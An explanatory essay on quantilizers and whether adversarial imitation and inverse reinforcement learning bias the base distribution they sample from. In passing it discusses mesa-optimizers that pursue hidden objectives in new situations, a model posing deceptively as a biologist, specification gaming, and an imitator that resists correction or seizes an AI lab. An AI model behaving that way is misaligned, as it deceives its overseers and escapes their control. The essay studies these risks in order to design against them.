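# Whether adversarial imitation and inverse reinforcement learning put optimization into a quantilizer's base distribution

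## Quantilizers, human imitation and three meanings of "optimization"

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an AI system that chooses at random among the better options open to it instead of taking the single best one. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in 2015 to address a familiar problem with maximizing. The score that designers give a system leaves out things they care about, so a system that searches hard enough finds options that score well but aren't what the designers wanted. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling in one spot to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race.

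A quantilizer limits this by drawing its options from a base distribution, a range of actions that people already have reason to think acceptably safe. The usual candidate is the range of actions a human might take in the same position. Nobody can write that distribution down, so in practice someone has to train an imitator. Some of the strongest methods use reinforcement learning (trial and error in pursuit of a reward) with a learned reward. The actions of an imitator trained this way may still be a fair sample of human behavior, or the imitator may have become the sort of optimizer that quantilizers were meant to replace.

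### The definition and the bound

A quantilizer is defined by a base distribution p, which gives each action a the probability p(a); a utility function U, which scores the actions; and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It ranks the actions by U, keeps the top-ranked actions whose total probability under p is q, and samples from them in proportion to p. When q = 1, it copies the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action that the base distribution can produce.

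Suppose a human would choose plan A with probability 0.05, B with 0.15, C with 0.30 and D with 0.50, and that U ranks the plans A, B, C, D from best to worst. A 0.1-quantilizer keeps the top 0.1 of this probability, which is all of A's 0.05 and 0.05 of B's. It picks A half the time, B half the time, and never C or D. A is now ten times as likely as before, and B a little over three times. A q-quantilizer only discards part of the distribution and scales up the rest by 1/q, so no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was.

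The safety bound follows at once. Write Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability of action a, and let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Then

Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action a, and so

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a)c(a).

The second line comes from multiplying the first by c(a) and summing over all actions, which is why the cost must not be negative. The expected cost of using the quantilizer is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives this factor as 10 for a quantilizer that draws from the top 10 percent and 100 for the top 1 percent.

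If a human doing the job causes one disaster in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 over that human's actions causes at most one in ten thousand. The rate reaches that limit only if every disastrous action is in the top hundredth of the ranking. If disasters are spread evenly across the ranking, the rate stays at one in a million.

The bound holds for every non-negative cost function, so nobody has to know what the cost is. This separates a quantilizer from other compromises between copying and optimizing. Carey shows that a strategy which ever takes an action outside the base distribution has no guarantee, because all of an unforeseen cost might lie on that action. The same goes for a system with a continuous range of actions that adds a bonus for human-likeness to its task score and then takes the single action with the best total, because any one action in a continuous range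 has a base probability of zero.

The cost must, however, count harms without subtracting benefits. The unplanned effects of a human's actions might average out to zero because large harms and large benefits cancel, and a quantilizer could keep the harms and lose the benefits. Carey calculates that if the unstated effects of an action can be worth up to b, the guaranteed level falls by a further (1−q)b/q, which is 99b at q = 0.01.

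Repeated choices also weaken a quantilizer's guarantee. Two separate choices at q = 1/8 can make a particular pair of actions 64 times as likely as the base distribution does, whereas a single draw over pairs can make it at most eight times as likely. For long tasks, it is safer to treat a whole plan or policy as the "action".

### What the bound asks of the base distribution

The two-line proof holds whatever process produced p, with or without optimization, because the bound depends on p only through its expected cost. A base distribution produced by intense search therefore gives a useful bound if its expected cost is small, while random settings of the valves in a chemical plant don't, because their expected cost is high even though no search was involved. People give "a human would do this" as their reason for believing that the expected cost is small.

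It is a fairly good reason. In Carey's version of the assumption, a teacher may leave requirements out of the instructions but will mostly respect them in the demonstrations, so human conduct carries information about costs that nobody thought to list. Testing would also be a poor substitute for this assumption. Someone who watches n attempts without a disaster can conclude, at 95 percent confidence, only that the disaster rate is below about 3/n, so confirming a rate below one in a million would take about three million attempts.

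In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues name the choice of base distribution as the main problem with quantilizers. The distribution has to be safe to sample from, but a random draw from its top 1 percent also has to be likely to solve the task. As a practical solution, *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes training a generative model on human actions and sampling from that. A comment under the forum post *explained simply quantilizers* adds the remaining steps, which are to estimate the score threshold for the top fraction from samples and then keep sampling until an action meets it. At q = 0.01, this takes about a hundred samples per action.

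The safety record here is the human's, but the quantilizer samples from a model that imitates the human. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a language model that mostly writes as people do but occasionally writes as a deceptive AI posing as an able biologist. If such rare outputs score well, a small q makes them a large share of the outputs the quantilizer chooses from. The human's record therefore protects the user only to the extent that the imitator's expected cost is also small.

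### Behavioral cloning and compounding error

The simplest way to build an imitator is behavioral cloning. Engineers record what humans did in many situations and train a network to give the recorded actions a high probability. Formally, they choose the policy π that maximizes the sum of log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs of situation s and action a. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) describes the method as a foundation of large-scale robot control, and *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) points out that the standard pretraining of language models, predicting the next piece of human text, is also cloning. Behavioral cloning suits a quantilizer because it estimates how likely a human is to take each action.

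Carey built quantilizers this way for three simulated tasks, cloning only the human-played episodes that ranked in the top fraction on a deliberately faulty reward. One task used Hopper, a simulated robot that should travel forward and stay upright, but the faulty reward was for leaning forward. A reinforcement learner trained on that reward leaned and fell over, while the 0.01-quantilizer did much better than plain imitation on the true score. On the other two tasks, a car stuck between hills and a pinball game, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation but better than the reinforcement learners. The pinball result is awkward for the theory because the guarantee applied only to that task. Carey notes that only samples from the base distribution were available, and that the trained network only approximated the quantilizer in the theorem.

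Cloning is prone to errors over long tasks because its training data cover only situations that humans reached. A small mistake takes the cloned policy somewhere slightly unfamiliar, where it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further off. Researchers call this compounding error. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) calculates its size for a learner that never recovers. If the chance of a slip is ε at each of H steps, the first slip comes at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and all H−t+1 steps from there to the end go wrong. The expected number of wrong steps is then roughly εH²/2. With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, that is about five steps, compared with 0.1 if the policy recovered from each slip at once. For a quantilizer, this is a safety problem as well as a performance problem, because the policy ends up in situations where humans have no safety record.

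One remedy is to keep asking the expert for help. The DAgger algorithm, as *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it, runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the right action in the situations the policy reached, adds the answers to the data and retrains. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and adversarial imitation can work without further help from the expert. IRL infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations, while adversarial imitation trains the imitator to fool a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish the imitator from the human. Both methods score whole courses of behavior and use reinforcement learning in an inner loop to improve the imitator against that score, so it practices in the situations its own mistakes lead to. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) give freedom from compounding error as a main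 advantage of IRL over cloning.

It is less clear than it was how much cloning suffers from compounding error. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning with the logarithmic loss above avoids the squared term if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and one policy is used for every time step. But a quantilizer needs an expert whose actions vary, since it selects among the variations, and for such experts they found that the number of demonstrations required can still grow with the square of the task's length. Cloning has also done badly in some experiments. Park and Levine trained cloned policies on an endless stream of simulated demonstrations, so a shortage of data can't explain their results. On two manipulation tasks, policies that chose a new action at every step failed almost completely, while policies that committed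 to 25 steps at a time did far better. Compounding error is one possible explanation, but Park and Levine cite evidence against it. A policy that chooses at every step, but from slightly old observations, can do as well as one that commits in advance.

### What "optimization" can refer to

When people worry that an inner loop puts optimization into the base distribution, "optimization" can mean a search during training, a tilt in the resulting behavior, or a search inside the finished network. Each requires different evidence, and any of them can be present without the inner loop having done harm.

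*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) counts all learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible settings of a network's parameters for those that do well on some objective. Cloning is optimization in this sense too, since training a clone means searching for the parameters that make the recorded actions most probable. So the fact that an imitator was produced by optimization is not an objection to it. The inner loop does change the objective of the search, from agreement with a human action in a recorded situation to a high total of learned reward over behavior that the imitator generates for itself.

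A tilt is a systematic departure of the imitator's behavior from the human's, in the direction that the learned reward favors. Suppose human drivers pass cyclists at anything from one to two meters, and the learned reward rises slightly with distance. A tilted imitator passes at nearly two meters every time. A human might make any one of these passes, but the distribution is no longer the human one. This tilt is harmless, but a reward that rose with speed would produce a worse one. Tilt matters to the bound because it changes p, which may raise or lower the expected cost. In principle, anyone who can collect enough behavior from the imitator and the human can detect a tilt by comparing them.

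"Optimization" can also mean search inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented within it. When training produces such a network, they call the network a mesa-optimizer and the training algorithm the base optimizer. The mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one used in training. Behavior alone doesn't show whether a system is an optimizer in this sense. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle but runs no search; its designer did the searching. For the same reason, finding a reward function that fits a system's behavior is weak evidence that the system runs a search, since even a brick's behavior maximizes some suitably chosen function.

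Tilt and internal search can easily occur separately. A perfect imitator of a chess player might have to search through moves because the player does, but its play would show no tilt. A small network trained against a crude discriminator might be heavily tilted without doing any search.

A quantilizer itself also optimizes when it discards everything below the top fraction q. This selection can multiply expected cost by at most 1/q, a factor the designer knows in advance. The bound has no such factor for selection that occurred earlier, when the base distribution p was made, so any harm from that selection enters only through the expected cost of p.

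Three views of imitators with an inner loop follow from these distinctions. The first is that the loop is only a way to fit the human distribution. It is based on Ho and Ermon's proof that, in an idealized case, the trained imitator visits every state-action pair exactly as often as the expert does. The second is that real learned rewards are imperfect and leave a tilt. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, a discriminator that can judge grammar but not content trains an imitator to give grammatical answers that may be wrong. The third is that training may produce a mesa-optimizer, which could act as a human would in familiar situations but pursue its own objective in new ones.

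## How inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation train an imitator

IRL learns a reward and adversarial imitation learns a classifier, but Ho and Ermon showed that they solve versions of the same problem. Both methods train the imitator to reach each situation, and take each action there, as often as the human does. They use the learned reward or classifier to enforce that match.

### Occupancy measures

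The occupancy measure of a policy records how often it takes each action in each situation. Ho and Ermon define it as

ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s | π),

where the sum runs over the time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and P(s_t = s | π) is the probability that policy π is in situation s at step t. The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight, so the total stays finite even if the task never ends. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, also multiply the sum by 1−γ, which makes the entries add up to 1 like probabilities.

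Suppose a car starts in the left lane and moves to the right lane at the first step with probability 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the first step adds 0.1 to the occupancy measure's entry for changing lanes, and the car's possible actions in the right lane at the second step add 0.09 in total. If an imitator changes lanes at the first step with probability 0.2, both figures double. Comparing occupancy measures therefore accounts for the states that the imitator's own choices lead to, which cloning does not.

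Occupancy measures matter for quantilizers because they determine expected cost. If c(s,a) is the cost of taking action a in situation s, a policy's expected discounted total cost is Σ ρ_π(s,a)c(s,a), where ρ_π is the policy's occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected cost under every c.

The occupancy measure also determines the policy, since dividing ρ(s,a) by the total for situation s gives π(a|s). Bergerault and colleagues prove that this works only for situations the policy reaches with positive probability. If the human never drives on ice, an imitator that perfectly matches the human's occupancy measure might do anything on ice.

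An occupancy measure also doesn't record sequences. Two drivers could have identical occupancy measures even if one decides each morning whether to hurry all day and the other decides afresh at every junction. An imitator whose only input is the current situation will decide afresh at every junction, whichever driver it imitates. This matters for a quantilizer that selects among whole plans, because a full day of hurrying would be common for the first driver and very rare for that driver's imitator.

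### Maximum causal entropy

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), many different rewards can explain the same behavior. A reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behavior. Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out that even a more informative reward can take any values on courses of action the expert never follows, as long as those courses earn less total reward than the expert's.

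One early approach, which Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is to match features. An engineer picks measurable features of driving, such as speed and distance to the car ahead, and looks for a policy whose expected feature totals equal the human's. If the human's true reward is a weighted sum of those features, the imitator's expected reward equals the human's, whatever the weights are.

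Many policies can match the same totals, so the method needs a tie-breaker. Maximum causal entropy IRL chooses the matching policy with the most randomness in its actions, which it measures by the causal entropy

H(π) = E_π[Σ −γ^t log π(a_t|s_t)].

"Causal" means that each term depends only on what the agent knows when it acts. Ordinary entropy over whole trajectories would also count randomness in the environment. Gleave and Toyer note that maximizing ordinary entropy would favor actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes, a bad trait in a base distribution. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) describes the maximum causal entropy policy as the least biased explanation of the data.

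To find this policy, the algorithm gives each feature a weight and treats the weighted sum as a reward. It solves for the policy that maximizes this reward plus entropy, then compares the policy's feature totals with the human's. If the policy drives faster than the human, the algorithm lowers the weight on speed and solves again. The weights stop changing when the totals agree. The resulting reward is a by-product of this matching and need not resemble any goal the human has.

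In a one-step task, the resulting policy picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. In longer tasks, the exponent also includes expected future reward and entropy. Every action has a nonzero probability, so the model can represent a human's lapses as random mistakes. Fitting the model maximizes the probability of the demonstrations, as cloning does. Cloning adjusts the policy directly, while IRL adjusts a reward and derives the policy from it.

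### Why the learned cost drops out

Ho and Ermon dropped the hand-picked features and allowed a separate cost for every pair of situation and action, where a cost is just a negative reward. They added a regularizer ψ(c), a penalty that discourages some cost functions, and wrote IRL as

max over c of [ −ψ(c) + min over π of ( −H(π) + E_π[c] ) − E_human[c] ].

For a given cost function, the inner minimization finds the policy with the lowest expected cost minus an entropy bonus. The outer maximization finds the cost function under which the human does best relative to that policy. Reinforcement learning on that cost function, with the same entropy bonus, then produces the imitator.

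Ho and Ermon's Proposition 3.2 describes the imitator without mentioning the learned cost. Running IRL and then reinforcement learning gives the policy that minimizes

−H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_human).

The function ψ* finds the cost function that assigns the highest cost to the difference between the two occupancy measures, after subtracting the penalty ψ for using that cost function. It acts as a measure of distance from the human. The procedure therefore picks a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the human's, with some preference for randomness, and ψ determines how that closeness is measured.

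If ψ is constant, so that every cost function is equally acceptable, the match is exact (Corollary 3.2.1). If the imitator took even one action slightly more often than the human, some cost function could penalize that excess, and without regularization the penalty could grow without limit. Only a policy with no excess anywhere avoids this, so the preference for randomness doesn't affect the result.

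In the proof, the learned costs are Lagrange multipliers, the quantities that enforce constraints in an optimization problem. The problem here is to maximize causal entropy subject to one constraint for each pair (s,a), namely that the imitator's occupancy equals the human's. The algorithm raises the cost of pairs the imitator visits more often than the human does and lowers the cost of pairs it visits less often, until the occupancies match. Because causal entropy is strictly concave in the occupancy measure, exactly one occupancy measure is optimal at the final costs, and it is the human's.

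Suppose that in a one-step task the human picks action A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, while the imitator's split is 90/10. With the entropy credit, a 90/10 policy is the best response when B costs about 2.20 more than A. The imitator overuses A by 0.2, so the algorithm might raise A's cost by 0.2 and lower B's by 0.2. The best response then picks A 86 percent of the time. The next two rounds bring this to 81 and then 78 percent, and it approaches 70 as the cost gap approaches log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

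At that point, the imitator is both the optimal policy for a learned cost and an exact copy of the human. Training optimized by searching, but it did not tilt the imitator's choices away from the human's. Without the entropy credit, the same final costs would make A strictly better than B, and the best response would be to choose A every time.

The corollary assumes complete knowledge of the human's occupancy measure, unlimited freedom in the cost function, and an inner loop that fully solves its problem. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that exact matching isn't practical in large environments. A finite set of demonstrations leaves most state-action pairs with a count of zero, so an imitator that matched the data exactly could never do anything the human happened not to do while recording. A neural network also can't satisfy a separate constraint for every pair.

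### The GAIL loop

Ho and Ermon's practical method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), replaces the exact constraints with a classifier. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* to generate data such as images. A GAN trains a discriminator to tell generated samples from real data, and trains a generator to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as real.

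Write D(s,a) for the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the human. (Ho and Ermon's formulas use the probability that it came from the imitator, which is 1−D.) The discriminator's training raises

E_human[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))],

and the policy's training lowers it. For a fixed policy, the ideal discriminator is

D(s,a) = ρ_human(s,a) / (ρ_human(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a)).

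Ho and Ermon chose a regularizer ψ for which the distance ψ* equals the best value any discriminator can reach. Up to a constant, that value is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. GAIL's target can therefore still be the human's behavior, although an optional entropy bonus shifts it slightly.

The loop runs as follows.

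1. Run the current policy in the environment and record what it does.
2. Adjust the discriminator by one gradient step so that it better separates the new recordings from the human's.
3. Give each recorded pair a reward of −log(1 − D(s,a)), which is higher the more human the pair looks to the discriminator.
4. Adjust the policy by one reinforcement-learning step to raise its expected total reward, with a limit on how far it may move.
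5. Return to step 1.

An imitator's later situations depend on an environment that the algorithm can only learn about by acting in it. Step 4 therefore uses reinforcement learning, which credits each action with the scores that follow it as well as its own. An action that brings the car back to the middle of the lane earns credit for the human-looking driving it makes possible, and this is how the imitator learns to recover from its mistakes. A GAN for images doesn't need reinforcement learning, because training can pass the discriminator's gradient straight back into the generator.

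Other methods keep this loop and change the reward. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) treats the reward as a function of the discriminator's log-odds, which approximate log(ρ_human/ρ_π), and uses a language model to search for better functions.

Researchers also use the loop to train language models. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), a student model imitates a teacher, GPT-5-Chat. The researchers could collect the teacher's responses but couldn't see its internal probabilities. They first clone those responses to give the student a reasonable start. They then sample new responses from the student, train it with the discriminator's score as the reward, update the discriminator to rank the teacher's response above the student's, and repeat.

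People who build simulated users for testing chatbots use similar rewards. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, reward a model when a language-model judge finds its message hard to distinguish from one the real user could have written. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) gives a reward of 1 if a discriminator's score for "real" is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and adds a second reward for covering all the parts of an assigned task. Its developers warn that a simulator can game the coverage reward, so they designed it to give little credit for paraphrasing the instructions. Ho and Ermon's result doesn't cover this mixture of rewards, because the policy can now gain reward by departing from human behavior.

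### What the discriminator's score measures

The score D(s,a) depends on how often the human takes an action relative to the imitator, so it doesn't rate how good or how typical the action is. In the one-step example, the human chooses A over B 70/30 and the imitator does so 90/10. The ideal discriminator gives A a score of 0.7/(0.7 + 0.9) = 0.4375 and B a score of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. B scores higher, even though the human prefers A, because the imitator chooses B less often than the human does. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about language models, where the reward is higher for responses that are typical of the teacher relative to the student's responses in the comparison.

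The scores change as the imitator changes:

| Imitator's choice of A / B | Ideal score for A | Ideal score for B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 80 / 20 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 70 / 30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 0 / 100 | 1.00 | 0.23 |

If training froze the discriminator at the top row and maximized its score, the imitator would choose B every time. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) states the general rule that the best generator against any fixed discriminator puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring point. Each ordinary training step therefore partly collapses the imitator toward that point, and only the discriminator's next update stops the collapse.

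A frozen score could be much worse for a quantilizer than this example suggests. Suppose the human also takes some disastrous action C once in a million attempts, and the imitator never takes it. The ideal score for C is then 1, the highest possible, because only the human takes C. A policy that maximized this frozen score would choose C every time. A real discriminator would probably have no examples of C to learn from, so its score for C would depend on how it generalizes.

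Small alternating steps avoid the collapse. If the imitator shifts a little from A to B and the discriminator then adjusts, the gap between the scores shrinks. At 70/30 both scores are 0.5, and the imitator gains nothing by shifting further. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that a generator converges to the data distribution if its updates are small enough, the discriminator reaches its optimum before each one, and both have enough capacity. They acknowledge that their proof, which assumes the generator's probabilities are adjusted directly, doesn't carry over to adjusting the parameters of a neural network. They warn against training the generator too long without updating the discriminator.

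With large steps, the imitator can cycle forever. Once it always chooses B, the updated scores are 1 for A and 0.23 for B, so fully maximizing the score makes it always choose A. The scores then become 0.41 for A and 1 for B, and it switches back to B. Metz and colleagues saw this kind of cycling when they trained a small GAN on points from eight clusters arranged in a circle. The generator moved from cluster to cluster and never covered more than one at a time. When each generator update took account of the discriminator's next ten steps, the generator spread over all eight clusters.

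### How adversarial IRL recovers a reward

At GAIL's ideal endpoint, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every input, so it contains no information about what the human prefers. Adversarial IRL (AIRL) changes the discriminator's form so that it retains useful information. The idea goes back to Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*. They observed that the imitator's own probabilities are often available, so a discriminator can use them directly and estimate only the human's. They proved that a GAN with such a discriminator is equivalent to a form of maximum entropy IRL.

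Finn and colleagues scored whole courses of action, while Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, score single steps. Their discriminator is

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)),

where f is a learned function and π(a|s) is the imitator's known probability. The loop is the same as GAIL's, but the reward is log D − log(1−D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). The second term pays the imitator for choosing actions to which it gives a low probability, so an entropy bonus comes built in.

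When the imitator matches the human, D is 0.5 everywhere, and f(s,a) must equal the logarithm of the human's probability. In the example, f is log 0.7 = −0.36 for A and log 0.3 = −1.20 for B. The difference is 0.85, the same as the difference in cost under maximum entropy IRL. So f still encodes the preference for A, although the discriminator's output is the same for both.

A reward of this kind is still tied to the environment in which the human acted. For a commuter, f might favor turning left at the second light, which doesn't help when that road is closed. This is because different rewards can lead to the same behavior. For any function Φ of the situation, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ leaves the best policy unchanged, because the added terms cancel along the way. A learned reward may therefore contain a lot of this "shaping", which stops being harmless when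 the environment changes.

Fu and colleagues deal with this by splitting f into g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g is meant to be the true reward and h absorbs the shaping. They prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the situation, the environment is deterministic, and its situations are sufficiently connected. For the commuter, g would favor being at work, and a new policy trained on g could find another route. This helps when the environment changes and the task still needs doing, but the new route might be one that no human has taken, so the human's safety record wouldn't cover it.

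### Three possible base distributions

A base distribution from these methods could be the policy at equilibrium, the policy when training stopped, or a new policy optimized against the saved reward. In the one-step example, these can be three different distributions.

The equilibrium policy picks A 70 percent of the time. In general, it has the same occupancy measure as the human and therefore the same expected cost, which the quantilizer's bound depends on. Ho and Ermon's corollary describes this equilibrium policy, and a real training run can only approach it.

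Engineers end up with the policy as it was when training stopped. If they stop at 80/20 and only A is harmful, the expected harm is 14 percent above the human's. If the run is swinging widely and they stop while the policy always chooses B, any harm from B is more than three times as frequent as it was for the human. The training loop itself does not limit this factor, which could be far larger for an action the human rarely takes.

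Such swings do occur in adversarial imitation. Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) report in *C-GAIL* that performance oscillates on simulated robot tasks, and they prove that with GAIL's entropy bonus the human's policy isn't an equilibrium of the training. They added a term to the training objective that damps the oscillation and brings the imitator closer to the expert's distribution. The discriminator also contributes to the instability. According to *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025), the discriminator's decision boundary keeps shifting as the policy changes, and each policy update can produce behavior unlike anything it was trained on.

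According to *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), updating the discriminator only once per policy step also leaves it under-trained, which makes the reward noisy and easier to exploit. The paper's remedies are to update the discriminator several times per policy step, keep older samples in its training data, and cap extreme rewards. All of these keep the policy from changing much faster than the discriminator can adapt, a condition that Goodfellow and colleagues' proof also depends on.

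A new policy trained on the saved reward lacks that protection, because the discriminator no longer updates in response to it. With GAIL's score from the exact equilibrium, every policy in the one-step example scores equally well, so training could produce any of them. With the score saved at 90/10, the new policy always chooses B. With AIRL's f, it always chooses A if trained without the entropy bonus, and reproduces the 70/30 split if trained with the bonus at full weight.

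Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, tested this kind of retraining on simulated control tasks and found that policies trained from scratch on rewards from GAIL-like methods were consistently much weaker than the expert, even in the environment where the demonstrations came from. Older IRL methods solve the full reinforcement-learning problem each time they change the reward, which shows what a newly trained policy would do with it. GAIL and AIRL take only small policy steps, which saves much computation, but their final reward has only been used to train a policy that was already close to the human's. Sapora and colleagues got better results by averaging several reward models and by occasionally resetting the policy during training, so that the reward also had to work for policies that started far from the expert.

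## The view that the inner loop only fits the human distribution

People who hold this view accept that the inner loop optimizes, but argue that it does so only for resemblance to the human, so the finished imitator has no further goal. If they are right, a quantilizer can sample from the imitator much as it would from the human.

### A reward with nothing left to gain

The mathematical case starts from Ho and Ermon's proof that the ideal imitator matches the human's occupancy measure exactly. Once it does, GAIL's discriminator outputs 0.5 for every action, so every action earns the same reward of −log 0.5, or about 0.69, and the imitator can't earn more by changing its behavior. In maximum entropy IRL, the final reward still favors some actions, but the entropy bonus offsets the difference, so the imitator again gains nothing by changing its behavior.

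A learned reward also may not capture the goal of a task. Fu and colleagues found cases in which the simpler form of AIRL's reward, which has no separate shaping term, only encouraged an agent to copy the expert's actions. When they changed the environment, copying no longer worked, and the reward did not lead the agent to a better way of doing the task.

Even when every step earns the same reward, an imitator can increase its total reward if it can affect how long the task lasts. At 0.69 per step, a longer task earns more. In Hopper, a fixed positive reward for every step until the robot falls is enough to produce competent-looking behavior, with no information about the expert. Similarly, an imitator of someone who finishes a job and stops could gain by never finishing, at least until the discriminator adapted. Engineers can prevent this by making every episode the same length or by learning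 a reward for the state that follows the end of the task.

### Hugh, Arthur and Eva

Paul Christiano, who cowrote Finn and colleagues' paper on GANs and IRL, made the safety case in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, an essay on the website Arbital. He was looking for a way to train AI systems that can manipulate their users but can't yet imitate them.

The essay describes a game with three players. Hugh is a human with a task, such as writing an explanatory document of a given quality. Arthur is the imitator, and Eva is the discriminator. In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task, and Eva guesses which output came from whom. Arthur knows nothing about the task and tries only to pass as Hugh. Hugh must always do the task but otherwise tries to pass as Arthur. The game settles when Eva can't tell them apart, when Hugh can't do the task while looking like Arthur, or when Arthur can't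 look like Hugh.

Ordinary adversarial imitation has no equivalent of Hugh's effort to look like Arthur. Christiano explains why that effort is needed in a companion essay, *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. Suppose Hugh sometimes collects a star in a video game, which Arthur can't learn to do. Eva may learn that any player who collects a star is human. Arthur then chases stars and ends up with few points, even if it could have matched Hugh's score some other way. Christiano has a similar example about stacking blocks. The inner loop is then pursuing the learned reward rather than fitting the human distribution, which Arthur can't reach. Christiano's remedy is for Hugh to examine what Eva has learned and stop collecting stars.

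The remedy works only if Hugh and Arthur share a way of doing the task. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur can't learn to move by this method. Hugh also has to understand Eva's judgments well enough to adjust to them.

Christiano claims that no process in the game is "explicitly or implicitly optimizing for any external consequence". Arthur and Eva are trying to do well in a guessing game, and only Hugh chooses outputs for their effects on the world. A carefully engineered catastrophe is therefore much less likely, since nobody in the game would be engineering one. Eva is also a safeguard, because Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic. If Eva can recognize a catastrophic action, she will attribute it to Arthur, and Arthur will lose the round. The system can also refuse to carry out any action she attributes to him.

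This view is most convincing when Arthur hands in a document and the round ends. GAIL's imitator acts over many steps and earns credit for what its actions lead to, so it chooses actions for their consequences. Training favors consequences that make its later behavior look human to the discriminator. This aim is much narrower than most goals an AI system might have, but it still concerns the world outside the imitator.

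Christiano's version for everyday use avoids this by keeping the rounds short. Most of the time, the system carries out Arthur's action. Occasionally it pauses first, and Hugh, who hasn't seen Arthur's choice, produces his own action. Eva sees both and guesses which is which. Arthur gains a point if she is wrong and loses one if she is right. Arthur chooses every action to do well in that single round, assuming it will take place, and gets no credit for anything that happens later.

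Christiano also argues in his companion essay that reinforcement learning can be a "technical tool" for imitation. His example is Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's 2004 IRL method, which corresponds almost exactly to the game without Hugh's adjustments. Eva finds a reward that separates the human from every policy Arthur has tried, and Arthur trains a new policy on that reward. The resulting policy cannot outperform the human, and it reproduces every quirk of the demonstrations that the chosen features can measure.

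In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, Christiano describes a guarantee that resembles the quantilizer's. An imitator of whole courses of action can be roughly as good as the expert, at once, by every standard on which the discriminator can learn to tell courses apart. The guarantee is harder to get for single steps, because a discriminator might easily tell a winning game from a losing one and still be unable to tell a good move from a bad one. GAIL's discriminator scores single steps, so this difficulty applies to GAIL.

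Hugh's adjustments complicate things for quantilizers because the human safety record comes from people doing the job in their usual way, while Arthur learns from Hugh when he is trying to look like a machine. The adjusted behavior may be equally safe, since Hugh still chooses every demonstrated action, but the existing record isn't evidence of that.

### Indistinguishability as a safety argument

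Jessica Taylor made a related argument in 2019. She was replying to *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a forum post in which the AI researcher David Krueger worried that an imitator might learn to plan as humans do but toward different ends. Taylor suggested basing safety on the property that no discriminator of a given type, with given information, can tell the imitator from the human over a given range of situations. GANs are trained fairly directly for this property.

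Suppose the human accepts correction from others and the imitator does not. The imitator will eventually act differently from the human, and the discriminator can detect the difference. Taylor's example is a human who could violently take control of an AI laboratory but never does so in the training data. A discriminator wouldn't need to be very capable to predict that this person probably wouldn't do it in a new situation either, so it could easily identify an imitator that tried, and training would penalize the imitator.

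The argument depends on the discriminator correctly judging behavior that is absent from its training data. Taylor grants this, and thinks the judgment is easy when the takeover involves something as obvious as weapons. Takeovers could also be subtler, and for those Taylor would want a discriminator that is at least as capable as the imitator and can inspect the imitator's internal states. Taylor's reason is that noticing a harmful plan should be no harder than inventing one.

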